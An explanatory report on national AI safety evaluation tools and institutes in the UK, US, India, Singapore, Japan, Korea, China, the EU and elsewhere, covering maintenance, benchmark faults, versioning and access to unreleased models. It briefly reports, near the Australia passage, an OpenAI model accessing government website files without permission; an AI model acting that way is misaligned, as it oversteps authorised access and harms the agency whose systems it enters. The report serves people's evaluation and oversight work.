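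The sums are tiny compared with the institute's budget, which makes the shortage harder to defend. The institute's own staff used the maintainers' work. In September 2025, six people at UK AISI and two at the US centre sent detailed complaints. They didn't fully trust the tests, so they checked the code themselves before using it, and several teams were probably repeating the same checks. One more engineer on the shared version could have saved both governments time.

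Under the terms of India's stress-testing call, a team that wins a grant for a safety tool gets money for one year. After that, the team has to find other funds for repairs or do them unpaid.

### What the renamings changed

Politicians have renamed two of these bodies since the start of 2025. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025) said the change came "under the direction of President Trump".

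The third followed the president's choice of words. Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. By late October the US centre had its current name, CAISSI. NIST first published its general topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), in June 2017 and last changed it on 30 September 2026.

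The second US change seems to have been mostly a change in wording. In 2025 the centre's main job was to be industry's contact in government for testing and research on "commercial AI systems". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the sentence describing that job but changes the phrase to "commercial SI systems".

There is no clear case of a published tool disappearing because its institute was renamed. The evidence that tools survived is good for the UK, where Inspect has had frequent releases since February 2025. The UK AI Security Institute has also released new software under its new name, including optstop, which saves computing time by ending a test once the score is precise enough. The evidence is weaker for the US. NIST still lists news from the old AI Safety Institute beside news from CAISI, so it hasn't erased the earlier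 work, but this doesn't show that every download still works.

One reason for the continuity is that software addresses tend to outlast the bodies they are named after. UK AISI keeps its code in a GitHub account named after the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which the government broke up in February 2023, before the institute existed. Thousands of programs may point to that address, and keeping the old name does no harm.

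A new name can still affect which tests get built next. When the UK government announced the name change in 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The existing fairness tests stayed available, but researchers had less reason to hope that the institute would pay for new ones. This kind of political influence is hard to detect from outside, because a list of available tests doesn't show which ones were never commissioned.

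### Who looks after Inspect now

More tools have moved between organisations because of staff changes and contracts than because of politics. In 2024 JJ Allaire led Inspect's development as a staff engineer at UK AISI (Allaire, *Case Study*, 2024). The institute's announcement of its Engineering Playbook, a guide to its testing systems, now names him as Inspect's creator and a founder at Meridian Labs. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Meridian is a non-profit that specialises in AI evaluation and hosts Inspect.

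UK AISI and Meridian divide the work around Inspect. Inspect's documentation lists UK AISI as the developer of the sandboxes for larger computer systems and virtual machines. Meridian supplies a sandbox that runs on a commercial cloud service, a tool called Scout for analysing transcripts of a model's actions, and another called Viz for making charts. It also built the package that lets Inspect run tests from the Harbor framework, starting from an outside contributor's code. Other groups and individuals have added their own extensions.

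A non-profit can employ people that a government department might struggle to hire, since most of UK AISI's staff earn no more than £145,000 while AI companies offer some of them millions. It can also serve users outside the UK, and it may survive a change of government policy. Anthropic moved its testing tool Petri to Meridian because a company's tool for judging AI models is more credible when the company doesn't control it.

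The main drawback is that responsibility becomes less clear. UK AISI still presents Inspect as its own project, but Meridian hosts it, and it isn't obvious who would have the final say if they disagreed about a change. The MIT licence limits the damage, because the losing side could continue with its own copy. But two versions of Inspect would bring back much of the duplicated work that a shared framework avoids.

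Inspect also depends heavily on a few people. Allaire's account on PyPI, the site where most Python users get their software, lists 15 projects, including Inspect, Inspect Evals, Scout and the Harbor package. Other people presumably have publishing rights too. Relying on a few people is common in free software, but a user should want to know that a second person could release an urgent fix.

Apollo Research considered this risk before switching to Inspect. It tried the software and satisfied itself that the team would maintain it "for at least a few years", according to *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. That may not be long enough for a hospital that wants to compare its chatbot's results over a decade.

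Inspect Evals has also changed maintainers. UK AISI launched it with Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. Arcadia then managed it under contract, and by November 2026 Generality Labs was maintaining it. It appears to have always had a maintainer, but in autumn 2025 Arcadia warned that code reviews and bug fixes would "essentially come to a halt" without new funding.

### How tests break

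A test can stop working, or start giving wrong scores, even if nobody changes it. The most common cause is a change in software it depends on. Inspect Evals depends directly on more than a dozen packages, most of which depend on others. When Hugging Face released version 4.0.0 of a widely used library, some of its tests stopped running. One science test still doesn't run on Python 3.13 and later because it needs a package that Inspect Evals installs only for older versions of Python.

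A library update can change a test's results without causing a crash, which makes the problem harder to notice. For example, if a test uses only the first 100 questions in a dataset and a new version of a library loads the dataset in a different order, the test would run normally but the model would get different questions. Users might then mistake the change in the score for a change in the model. Authors can prevent this by specifying the exact version of every package, but old versions eventually stop working on new computers, and some have security holes that nobody will repair.

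Changes by AI companies cause similar trouble. Some agents run inside a sandbox and send their requests to a stand-in for the company's service, and the stand-in passes them to the model through Inspect. OpenAI changed its Python library, and from version 3.31 some of those exchanges failed. Inspect's changelog lists a fix in the release of 31 October 2026. Companies also withdraw models, which can make old results impossible to repeat.

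Faults in the questions and the scoring are harder to find, because the software runs as intended. Two audits in 2026 suggest that such faults are common even in famous benchmarks. In one, OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real projects, with automatic checks that decide whether a model's solution works. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company looked closely at 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct solutions.

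The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which it chose because models had failed them. Faulty checks are most likely to be found among such problems. The figure amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, and the 362 that OpenAI didn't examine may contain faults too. If all the faulty checks rejected every correct solution except the expected one, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score at most about 84%. A higher score might then be a sign that the model had memorised the expected solutions, and OpenAI did find that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

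Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed its own benchmark of very hard mathematics. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) reports that the update corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The hardest group shrank from 50 problems to 43. The 42% figure is more alarming than OpenAI's because it covers the whole benchmark. However, a small error in a question's wording may not have changed any model's score.

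Both organisations had the money and expertise to check their questions thoroughly, but a public platform that offers 200 tests can't do the same for each one. Inspect Evals includes a version of SWE-bench, and Arcadia's users raised concerns about the quality of its data in 2025, months before OpenAI published its audit.

Software can do part of the checking. *BenchMarker* (2026) presents a toolkit that uses Inspect to examine multiple-choice tests. Inspect's solver normally sends questions to a model, but here it can return the dataset instead. The scorers then check for contamination, shortcuts that let a model find the answer without knowing the subject, and badly written questions. A tool like this could screen hundreds of tests for little money. Its judgements can be wrong, so a person still has to check what it flags.

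Finally, a test can no longer show which model is safer once every model passes it. If one model refuses 197 of 200 harmful requests and another refuses 199, the gap is 0.01 with a standard error of about 0.01, so it could easily be chance, and two marking errors would be enough to erase it. The test is still worth running whenever a developer changes a chatbot, because a drop from 199 refusals to 150 would be a serious warning. Platforms should therefore label these tests instead of deleting them.

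### How Inspect Evals corrects a test

Scores from before and after a correction to a test may not be comparable, so Inspect Evals gives every test a version such as 3-A. Under its *Task Versioning*, the number goes up when a change could affect scores, for example a repaired scorer, new questions or different instructions to the model. The letter changes when users have to run the test differently, for example because an option has a new name. Old scores stay valid when only the letter changes, as in a move from 3-A to 3-B.

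Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses the example of MLE-Bench, in which models attempt machine-learning competitions. On 19 February 2026 the test became version 3-A, after the maintainers removed a competition about whales that was no longer available. A week later it became 4-B, after they raised the time limit for each sample to six minutes. A model could then do better just because it had more time.

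The guide uses made-up scores to show the effect. GPT-4o gets 0.909 on version 3, and GPT-5 gets 0.955 on version 4. The gap of 0.046 mixes two causes, the better model and the longer limit. There are two ways to separate them:

- Run the old model again on the new version. GPT-4o now gets 0.920, which reduces the gap to 0.035.
- Run the new model on the old version. GPT-5 gets 0.940 there, so the gap is 0.031.

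The standard errors are between 0.04 and 0.07, so none of these gaps would be good evidence that GPT-5 was better. Someone who compared the first two scores without checking the versions could have made two mistakes.

The first remedy is usually better because it uses the corrected test, but it costs more. If a table lists 30 models and each run costs $100, rerunning them all after each correction that affects scores costs $3,000. Models that their makers have withdrawn can't be rerun at all. The second remedy requires only one new run, but it keeps the old faults and sometimes won't work. The version of MLE-Bench from before 19 February still requires the missing whale competition, so a full run of it would probably fail.

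Users also have to look at the right version number. The whole package has its own number, and Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* classes a repaired scorer as a "patch", the smallest kind of release. Even a change from 0.30.0 to 0.30.1 could therefore alter every score on a particular test. Removing a test counts as a major change because it breaks other people's programs. Each test has its own changelog, which is the safest place to check.

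This system is careful, but it depends on people having time to use it. Someone has to notice a fault, produce a log that shows it and wait for an approved contributor to correct it. According to Abbas and colleagues, maintainers then had to repeat their manual checks after each update, though they hoped to automate them. Since May 2026, the collection has included some tests only as links, and the outside author of such a test has to correct it and submit the new version. If the author has lost interest, the maintainers can remove the link or, if the licence allows, copy the test and maintain it themselves.

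### The World Privacy Forum's review

Concern about faulty tools in government collections is older than most of these platforms. In December 2023, before Inspect or AIKosh was public, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed AI governance tools in *Risky Analysis*, a report for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. The term "governance tool" covers guidance documents and self-assessment questionnaires as well as software.

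The review covered 18 tools used by governments and international organisations. It found "faulty fixes" in 38% of them, or about seven, according to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*. These were methods for measuring or improving an AI system, mainly its fairness or explainability, that were ineffective or unsuitable outside their original use. IAPP's *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* adds that some tools had reached users without thorough vetting, and many lacked documentation on what they were and how they worked.

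The four-fifths rule from US employment law shows how a measure that is reasonable in one setting can fail in another. Under this rule of thumb, a hiring process needs a closer look if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. If an employer hires 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.75, so the process fails. Suppose a developer applies the same rule to a medical system that detects a disease in 98% of men who have it and 96% of women who have it. The ratio is 0.98, so the system passes easily, even though it misses sick women at twice the rate of sick men. The rule compares detection rates, but the relevant comparison here is between the rates of missed cases.

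The review is better evidence that official backing doesn't guarantee a sound method than it is of the error rate for safety software in general. The 38% comes from a small sample, and the review seems to have counted a long guidance document that recommended one bad measure the same as a program built around it. The figure also isn't the share of faulty entries in the OECD's catalogue, because the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Tool Types and Features Chart* (2023) lists the whole catalogue as one item, of the type "Catalog".

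VentureBeat also noted that Microsoft, IBM and Google had developed or spread some of the tools and techniques while making many of the AI systems that such tools measure. All three were premier members of the AI Verify Foundation in 2023. These overlapping roles are a good reason to publish the minutes of committees like the foundation's, though they don't show that the companies weakened any test. The companies' engineers also know a great deal about testing.

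Biometric Update's *WPF calls for NIST and OECD to take over standard setting* reported that the World Privacy Forum wanted NIST to develop recommendations for creating, evaluating and using governance tools, and the OECD to write a definitive guide to best practice. The Forum's researchers were already members of OECD expert groups, so they could raise the matter directly. It is unclear whether the OECD changed its catalogue as a result. The catalogue now removes entries that go two years without an update, which would clear out abandoned tools but not a bad fairness measure whose author keeps updating its entry.

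### What the disclaimers leave to users

In the disclosures for its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the OECD now warns users that outside contributors supplied most of the entries, and that it asks them to verify their information but does not check it independently. The disclosures are undated and don't mention the 2023 review, so they are weak evidence that the OECD was responding to it.

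Under AIKosh's terms, IndiaAI offers everything on the portal "as is" and does not promise that it is accurate, secure or free of viruses, or that anyone will correct errors. Users are responsible for any damage that follows from a download, and they agree to cover AIKosh's costs if their use of the service leads to a claim. If a hospital relied on a faulty safety filter from the portal and a patient sued, the hospital could have to pay the government's legal costs as well as its own.

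An addendum to IndiaAI's March 2025 call for datasets extends the call's review guidelines to models and use cases. It doesn't mention toolkits, the category in which AIKosh lists its guardrails.

Some protection of this kind is reasonable. Most free software comes with a similar disclaimer, and a public body that had to pay for every mistake in every tool it listed would probably list none. But a body can refuse legal liability and still promise to deal with faults. In 2025 the maintainers of Inspect Evals set themselves three days to answer a bug report, though the software had no warranty. AIKosh and the OECD could each add a button for reporting faults, a target for replying and a public list of known problems beside each tool. Before installing the filter, a hospital could then check whether anyone had reported the fault.

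## How national approaches differ

Governments publish tests for different dangers. The British and American institutes concentrate on severe misuse, such as AI helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The British institute also studies what AI agents do without supervision. India has mostly funded work on bias, deepfakes and local languages, while Singapore helps companies test their own applications. The table covers these four countries and seven other jurisdictions. Each date shows when the tool, institute or law appeared or took effect.

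| Jurisdiction | Public tool or body | Harms it tests for | Who builds the tests | Intended users | Legal duty or reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Inspect (May 2024) | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous behaviour | A government institute and outside contributors | Researchers, developers, other governments | None |
| US | Dioptra (new version July 2024) | Attacks on models; the US centre also tests for cyber and biological misuse | NIST, sometimes with companies | Developers, buyers, auditors, researchers | No federal duty; Texas rewards testing (January 2026) |
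| India | AIKosh (March 2025) | Bias, deepfakes, privacy | Universities and companies, some with grants | Start-ups, public bodies, auditors | None |
| Singapore | Moonshot (May 2024) | Harmful or unreliable answers from applications | A state-owned foundation with company members | Compliance teams, developers | None |
| Japan | AI safety evaluation environment (September 2025) | Ten areas, including toxic output, fairness and privacy | A government institute, advised by companies | Businesses that develop or provide AI | AI Act (September 2025), with no duty to test |
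| South Korea | Institute (November 2024) and separate public test sets | Cyber and biological misuse, locally specific harms | State researchers, companies, universities | Korean developers | Risk assessment for the largest systems (January 2026) |
| China | FlagEval and OpenCompass (2023) | Mostly general ability, with some safety tests | State-backed research institutes | Developers, researchers | Security assessment for many public services (August 2023) |
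| EU | AI Office (2024) | Severe misuse, loss of control, manipulation | Contractors | Mainly the Office itself | Evaluation of the most capable models (August 2025) |
| France | INESIA (early 2025) | Security and reliability | Four existing public bodies | Government, industry | EU law |
| Canada | Institute (November 2024) | A broad research programme | Government and academic researchers | Researchers, government | None |
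| Australia | Institute (announced November 2025) | Not yet clear | A government institute | Mainly government | None |

None of the eleven appears to require companies to use its own public tool. China, South Korea and the EU make some developers assess their systems, but the developers can choose their own software. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 instead encourages testing by giving a company a defence if it discovers a violation through its own tests, including red teaming. The company could use Dioptra, Inspect or a commercial product for those tests.

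### Four answers to what safety means

In July 2026 the US centre, then called CAISI, tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, a ZDNet Korea article by 김 (2026), reports that the centre examined whether the model could support cyberattacks, whether it posed biological risks and whether users could get round its safeguards. The article describes a similar programme at UK AISI that also covers chemical risks and autonomous behaviour.

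Suppose a company has built a chatbot that advises farmers in Hindi. A test in the British or American style would check whether it helps someone write malware. One of the projects India funded would check whether it gives women worse advice than men. Singapore's approach would test the finished service, including whether it quotes the right pesticide dose from the company's documents. The chatbot could easily pass one of these tests and fail the other two.

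These priorities don't limit the software, and an Indian university could write its gender-bias benchmark for Inspect.

Singapore emphasizes finished applications for a technical reason. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a post in a series from an international network of institutes, points out that people use AI through complete systems. A system may add document search, filters and other tools to the model. If an airline connected a model with excellent scores to last year's refund policy, customers would get wrong answers that no test of the model alone would reveal.

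### Singapore's assurance pilot

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation tried this approach on real products in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which they launched in February 2025. They published the results that May. The pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Resaro, for example, tested the Singapore company Tookitaki's software, which summarises money-laundering alerts for bank investigators. Changi General Hospital also took part.

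The organisers drew four main lessons:

- Testers should choose risks that matter for the particular application. An invented name in a money-laundering summary could send investigators after an innocent customer, while a rude phrase would matter much less.
- Nobody had suitable test data ready. People had to write realistic and difficult cases, often with help from AI.
- Checking only the final answer may not be enough. If a summary leaves out a payment, the tester needs to know whether the search step missed it or the model ignored it.
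- Human marking is too slow for large tests, so testers need model graders. They also need people to design the graders carefully and compare their marks with human ones.

If every application needs its own test cases, as the second lesson suggests, a ministry can't meet that need by adding a larger general benchmark to its public platform. It can still supply the software, methods for writing new cases, and examples from similar companies.

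The pilot is much better evidence about how to test applications than about how safe they are. Its 17 organisations volunteered and probably took safety more seriously than most. The lessons also don't include a failure rate across the 17 applications, which would have been hard to interpret because the pairs tested for different things.

### Japan's evaluation tool

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. In September 2025 the institute released its AI safety evaluation environment, with source code and test data. The institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) calls the environment a reference implementation, meaning companies can use it as it is or copy parts of it into their own tools.

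The institute had already published two guides, one on what to evaluate and one on red teaming. Companies found it hard to turn that advice into questions they could put to a system, and the tool does some of this work for them. It follows ten headings from the first guide:

1. toxic output
2. misinformation and manipulation
3. fairness and inclusion
4. high-risk and unintended use
5. privacy
6. security
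7. explainability
8. robustness
9. data quality
10. verifiability

Several of these are difficult to score by sending prompts to a model, so the tool combines automatic tests with questions for the company. In *AISIの活動紹介*, the institute's director, 村上 (2026), gives two examples: whether the company properly tracks where its data came from, and whether it has written a system card, which describes the system and its limits. A company could answer yes to both and still have a dangerous product, so the answers are evidence about its management more than about the model's behaviour.

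Japan combines existing open-source tools with its own software. Slides from the director of the Japan AI Safety Institute show tools such as Inspect handling the standard automatic tests, while the institute's developers concentrated on the parts that follow its own guides. A summary of the institute's evaluation guide also lists Inspect and Moonshot among the tools its staff consulted. This division is sensible because Japan would gain little from writing another program to send prompts and record replies.

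About ten companies, including NTT, NEC, Fujitsu and Microsoft, joined a task force in October 2025 to try the tool and suggest improvements. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) reports that they found too few ready-made test sets for particular uses. Members wanted faster processing, clearer warnings about critical risks, an explanation of each judgement and a choice of grader models. They also wanted tests for Japanese concerns such as public morality and risks to particular age groups.

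The larger complaint was that nobody had set a pass mark. If a company's chatbot refuses 93% of harmful requests, its managers still don't know whether they can release it. The task force reported that unclear thresholds could delay or prevent the use of generative AI. Safety staff also had trouble showing their colleagues a financial return on testing.

Japanese law currently gives these platforms little help. The AI Act, fully in force since 1 September 2025, mainly promotes research and use. It obliges businesses to cooperate with government measures but doesn't require any particular test. The task force interviewed four outside experts, including lawyers, and one suggestion from the interviews was that test results should count as evidence of reasonable care. A company facing a lawsuit could then show the court what it had checked. If courts accepted this, firms would have a strong reason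 to test even without a legal duty, but a firm might choose the easiest test that still looked respectable.

Some of Japan's test data comes from partners of the Japan AI Safety Institute. The National Institute of Informatics has published AnswerCarefully, a Japanese safety dataset. 鈴木 (2026) explains in *LLM勉強会 安全性WGの取り組み* that its developers adopted the categories of an existing dataset, Do-Not-Answer, to get broad coverage quickly. The Japan AI Safety Institute's (2025) list of partner projects includes a dataset on false information in social media and an automated red-teaming project. The list shows that this work was under way in September 2025, but doesn't show whether all of it could be downloaded.

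A national benchmark is at an earlier stage. The institute brought companies and researchers together in October 2025, and their subcommittees spent the following months on design and sample data. In May 2026 the director described the benchmark as a future foundation for the institute's testing.

### South Korea's institute and its test sets

South Korea's AI safety institute opened on 27 November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research body under the science ministry. It tests whether models will help with hacking or give dangerous biological information, and whether their safeguards can be bypassed. In September 2026 it had six technical evaluators and five AI servers, two of them rented, according to figures that a member of parliament obtained and 김 reported. The member's office considered this too little to test the largest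 models properly.

In May 2026 the institute listed 42 models that its small team had tested in the 16 months to April, or seven per evaluator if the team stayed the same size. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) reported that the list gave the models' names and the subjects of the tests but no scores. Outsiders couldn't use it to choose a safer model. The main exception was Kanana, from the internet company Kakao, whose results the institute had published with a Korean standards association.

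In June the institute began to publish more, starting with detailed results from joint work with Singapore on AI agents, though it replaced the models' names with letters. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, said it would disclose as much as possible in future unless the company concerned refused, but a company with a bad result has the strongest reason to refuse.

The institute has its own testing platform, which its staff demonstrated to an *Electronic Times* reporter (정, 2026, *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다*). It has also written test data in Korean and agreed to use them with OpenAI. Neither the platform nor the data appears to be available for download. Under a separate agreement, Kakao will supply the institute with models and agents for testing before and after release, and the two plan to build a tool together (심, *카카오, 인공지능안전연구소와 AI 안전성 평가 체계 구축*). The agreement lets them negotiate how much of the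 results to publish.

Korea's public test sets come from other organisations, although the state paid for at least one. ETRI researchers used science ministry funding to make HoliSafe-Bench, which tests models that handle both images and text. Anyone can download it from Hugging Face, along with six models the researchers trained to be safer. The telecoms company KT and Korea University have released a larger set, KSAFE-MM, with 14,135 samples. Some adapt worldwide risks to Korean culture, and others cover local issues such as the disputed Dokdo islands, according to 서 in *KT, 한국형 AI 안전성 평가 기준 공개…전세사기·독도 이슈 반영*.

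KSAFE-MM also covers fraud involving *jeonse*, a Korean lease in which the tenant pays a very large deposit instead of monthly rent. A translated American test would probably not include this fraud, since few Americans rent that way. Kim Myung-joo said that a model's safety results can differ between English and Korean, so good scores in English are weak evidence that a model is safe for Korean users.

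Building a local test by hand is slow. KT's researchers automated nearly all of the work, from collecting sensitive topics to making pictures and writing attack prompts. They tried the same method in Japanese, which suggests that other countries could copy it with little effort. But an automated pipeline can repeat the same mistake in thousands of questions, so someone who knows the country still has to check a sample.

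Researchers from Korea's institute also took part in XL-SafetyBench, which AIM Intelligence (2026), a company that sells AI safety products, announced in June. The benchmark's 5,500 cases cover ten countries, including India, France and the United Arab Emirates. It is meant to distinguish models that recognise a local danger from those that avoid the question. A model that refuses to discuss a *jeonse* (lump-sum deposit) lease because it doesn't understand it would seem safe if the test only counted refusals, but it wouldn't warn the tenant about possible fraud.

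### China's platforms

FlagEval and OpenCompass are more like Inspect Evals than Moonshot. Both collect many benchmarks, which developers use to compare models on language, reasoning, mathematics and code. Safety tests are a smaller part of both.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit supported by the science ministry and Beijing's city government, launched FlagEval in June 2023. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, another state-backed institute, released OpenCompass the same year under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The two institutes control what goes into the official versions and rankings. Both also develop models, so each has reason to favour tests on which its own models do well, though this isn't evidence that either has.

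The security assessment that Chinese law requires is separate from both platforms. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services able to influence public opinion have had to undergo this assessment, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, enforces. Under a February 2024 technical document, a company had to keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more. The model also had to refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions.

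This gives Chinese companies the pass mark that the Japanese task force wanted. It also shows a danger of official pass marks. The questions include political content that the government wants models to avoid, so a high score could mean that a chatbot won't explain how to make a weapon, that it won't criticise the state, or both. Anyone reusing the results abroad would need separate scores for the two groups of questions. Companies also write their own question banks, so two services could both score 96% on tests of very different difficulty.

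### The EU, France, Canada and Australia

The EU has a strong testing law but few public tools of its own. The European Commission's AI Office, set up in 2024, promotes the use of AI and enforces the AI Act. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. The Office doesn't appear to have released a general framework like Inspect. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total to provide technical help on severe misuse, loss of control, manipulation and the testing of agents. The contractors' work may not become public.

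The closest thing to an EU testing tool, COMPL-AI, came from outside the Commission. ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow released it in October 2024. It translates parts of the AI Act into benchmarks that show developers where a model may fall short. Passing it doesn't prove that a developer has obeyed the law, but under EU law, companies that follow an officially recognised European standard are presumed to comply. If such a standard included a particular test, far more companies would run it than if it were only available to download.

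France created INESIA, its national institute for evaluating AI and its security, in early 2025. It is a partnership, not a new legal body, between the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government team that studies digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's business department coordinate it. The measurement laboratory was already testing AI products before INESIA was created. INESIA doesn't seem to have published a reusable tool under its own name.

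Canada opened its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million for five years. Much of the work goes through existing research organisations. Canada's clearest contribution to shared software is indirect, through the Vector Institute in Toronto, which helped UK AISI launch Inspect Evals. 村上's slides group Canada with Singapore and South Korea as countries that rely on open source and researchers. That describes Canada better than South Korea, whose institute keeps its platform and most of its scores private.

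Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and expected it to start work in early 2026. The institute doesn't appear to have released any tests. The need for tests became more obvious in September 2026, when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had accessed files on a government website without permission. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* described this as one of the first known cases of its kind at a public agency.

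### Access to unreleased models

A government that wants to find dangers before the public does needs access to the model before its release, which no download can provide. Two years after his institute opened, Kim Myung-joo named access as one of its main unsolved problems in an interview with 김 (2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. South Korea had safety agreements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic by then, but he said companies still don't give the institute access just because it wants to test something. He also made clear that the institute can't approve or stop a release and can only give evidence to those who decide.

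UK AISI was in a much stronger position, with several years of voluntary agreements, when it lost access to a model in September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only, and the institute had not tested it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access to the model. He also said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

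Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. A senior US official said the administration wanted to ensure American systems were secure first, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which quoted Politico. If that had always been the policy, it is hard to see how the British tested so many earlier models before release. The official may have meant a recent policy, or one that officials had not enforced.

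The request was for a delay rather than a permanent ban, but a delay can still defeat the purpose. If American tests take three weeks and the company releases the model after two, British testers start a week after everyone else. They couldn't rely on a public release for access to Mythos 5.1 either, because the company chose who could use the model.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in October that the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express noted that he did not name all of them. He also did not say that the institute had ever lost access more widely. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* treats the news as a reversal by the US. The public evidence for that comes mostly from the British side, and Gemini wasn't one of the models in the September reports. Narayan was confident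 about access but said that a country that relies on "someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

Inspect worked as before throughout the dispute. The US centre had already adopted Inspect's sandboxes, so American officials could have used British software to test a model that British officials weren't allowed to see. Publishing a good tool may help an institute get access to models by earning developers' trust, but it doesn't give the institute a right to that access or a way to regain it.

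A law can create a limited right of access to models. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it and, since August 2026, to fine a company that refuses. This works only if the company wants European customers. A company could also launch a model in the US first and offer it in Europe months later, and the power would be of little use before the first release. Britain has no equivalent law, but its agreements with companies gave it earlier access to many models than the EU's power would have guaranteed.

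Once Z.ai or Meta publishes a model's weights, any institute with enough computing power can test the model without asking the developer. Smaller institutes can do useful work on these models, as South Korea's did with some of the 42 models it tested. But they would get access to each model only after attackers could download it too.

### Why governments made different choices

One explanation is that a country tests what its own companies make. The US has the leading developers, so its government worries about what the strongest models can do and has easier access to them. India, Singapore and Japan mostly use models built by others or make less powerful ones, and their tools address problems in everyday products.

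Having leading AI developers does not explain which countries build public tools to test for dangerous abilities. Britain built the best-known public framework for these tests, even though London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American company and the September dispute showed how far Britain depends on decisions in Washington. China has several leading developers, but its public platforms mainly measure general ability. Chinese institutes may test for severe misuse in private, in which case the public tools give a misleading picture of the country's testing.

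The other explanation is that a tool reflects the task of the ministry behind it. A development ministry would fund practical projects and local start-ups, as India's electronics and IT ministry has. Singapore's IMDA promotes and regulates the digital economy, and Moonshot helps firms sell AI that customers trust. Japan's institute is part of an agency that promotes information technology, and its stated aims include innovation as well as safety. The Chinese platforms also fit this explanation, since science officials want to know which models are best. In France, a security secretariat and a business department share the work, which matches the mix of members.

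The ministry explanation only partly fits the US. NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce, which is responsible for trade and industry, but the centre tests models for cyber and biological dangers. The centre's role as industry's main contact in government does fit. Its test of GLM-5.2 may fit as well, since finding weaknesses in a Chinese model could help American companies sell theirs. That motive is only a guess, and the test would be useful to anyone who runs the model.

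| | Severe misuse is the main concern | Other concerns come first |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts leading developers | US | China |
| Hosts few or none | UK, South Korea | India, Singapore, Japan |

Britain and South Korea fit neither explanation. Their institutes test mainly for security threats, although neither country controls the leading companies and both institutes answer to science and technology ministries. The EU is also a partial exception. Its AI Office is part of the European Commission, which is best known for market regulation, but the Office has commissioned work on weapons and loss of control. The wording of the AI Act, which covers "systemic risk" from powerful models, explains this work better than the Office's place in the Commission does.

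South Korea probably made its choice partly in imitation of Britain. Kim Myung-joo told 김 that Britain leads the world in testing methods and that his institute is trying to catch up. Britain has also influenced Japan, whose prime minister called in December 2025 for an institute of 200 people, explicitly on the British scale. Japan's institute had about 30 staff the following March. Its director now wants it to evaluate models itself as well as publish guides for business.

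The two main explanations can't account for Japan's shift, because the ministry and the list of leading developers had stayed the same while the models had changed. In her May 2026 slides, 村上 points to Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model publicly because of its cyber abilities, and argues that such dangers need testing. An attack by an AI agent can reach a country with no AI industry, as Australia found. If such dangers are what drive governments, more of them will want tests for severe misuse, and they will need access to other countries' models to run those tests in time.

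## How countries pool their tools and tests

A country whose institute has six evaluators can't write every test it needs. It can borrow tools from other countries or run tests with them, and governments have tried both. The Trusted AI Commons, an outcome of India's 2026 AI summit, is meant for sharing tools. An international network of AI safety institutes runs the joint tests.

### The Trusted AI Commons

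The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. Its declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has one sentence on the Commons. In it the signatories "recognize the development" of a voluntary, non-binding platform for technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices, which everyone can use and adapt. They also recognise an accompanying voluntary guidance note. The declaration gives no budget, host or opening date for the platform.

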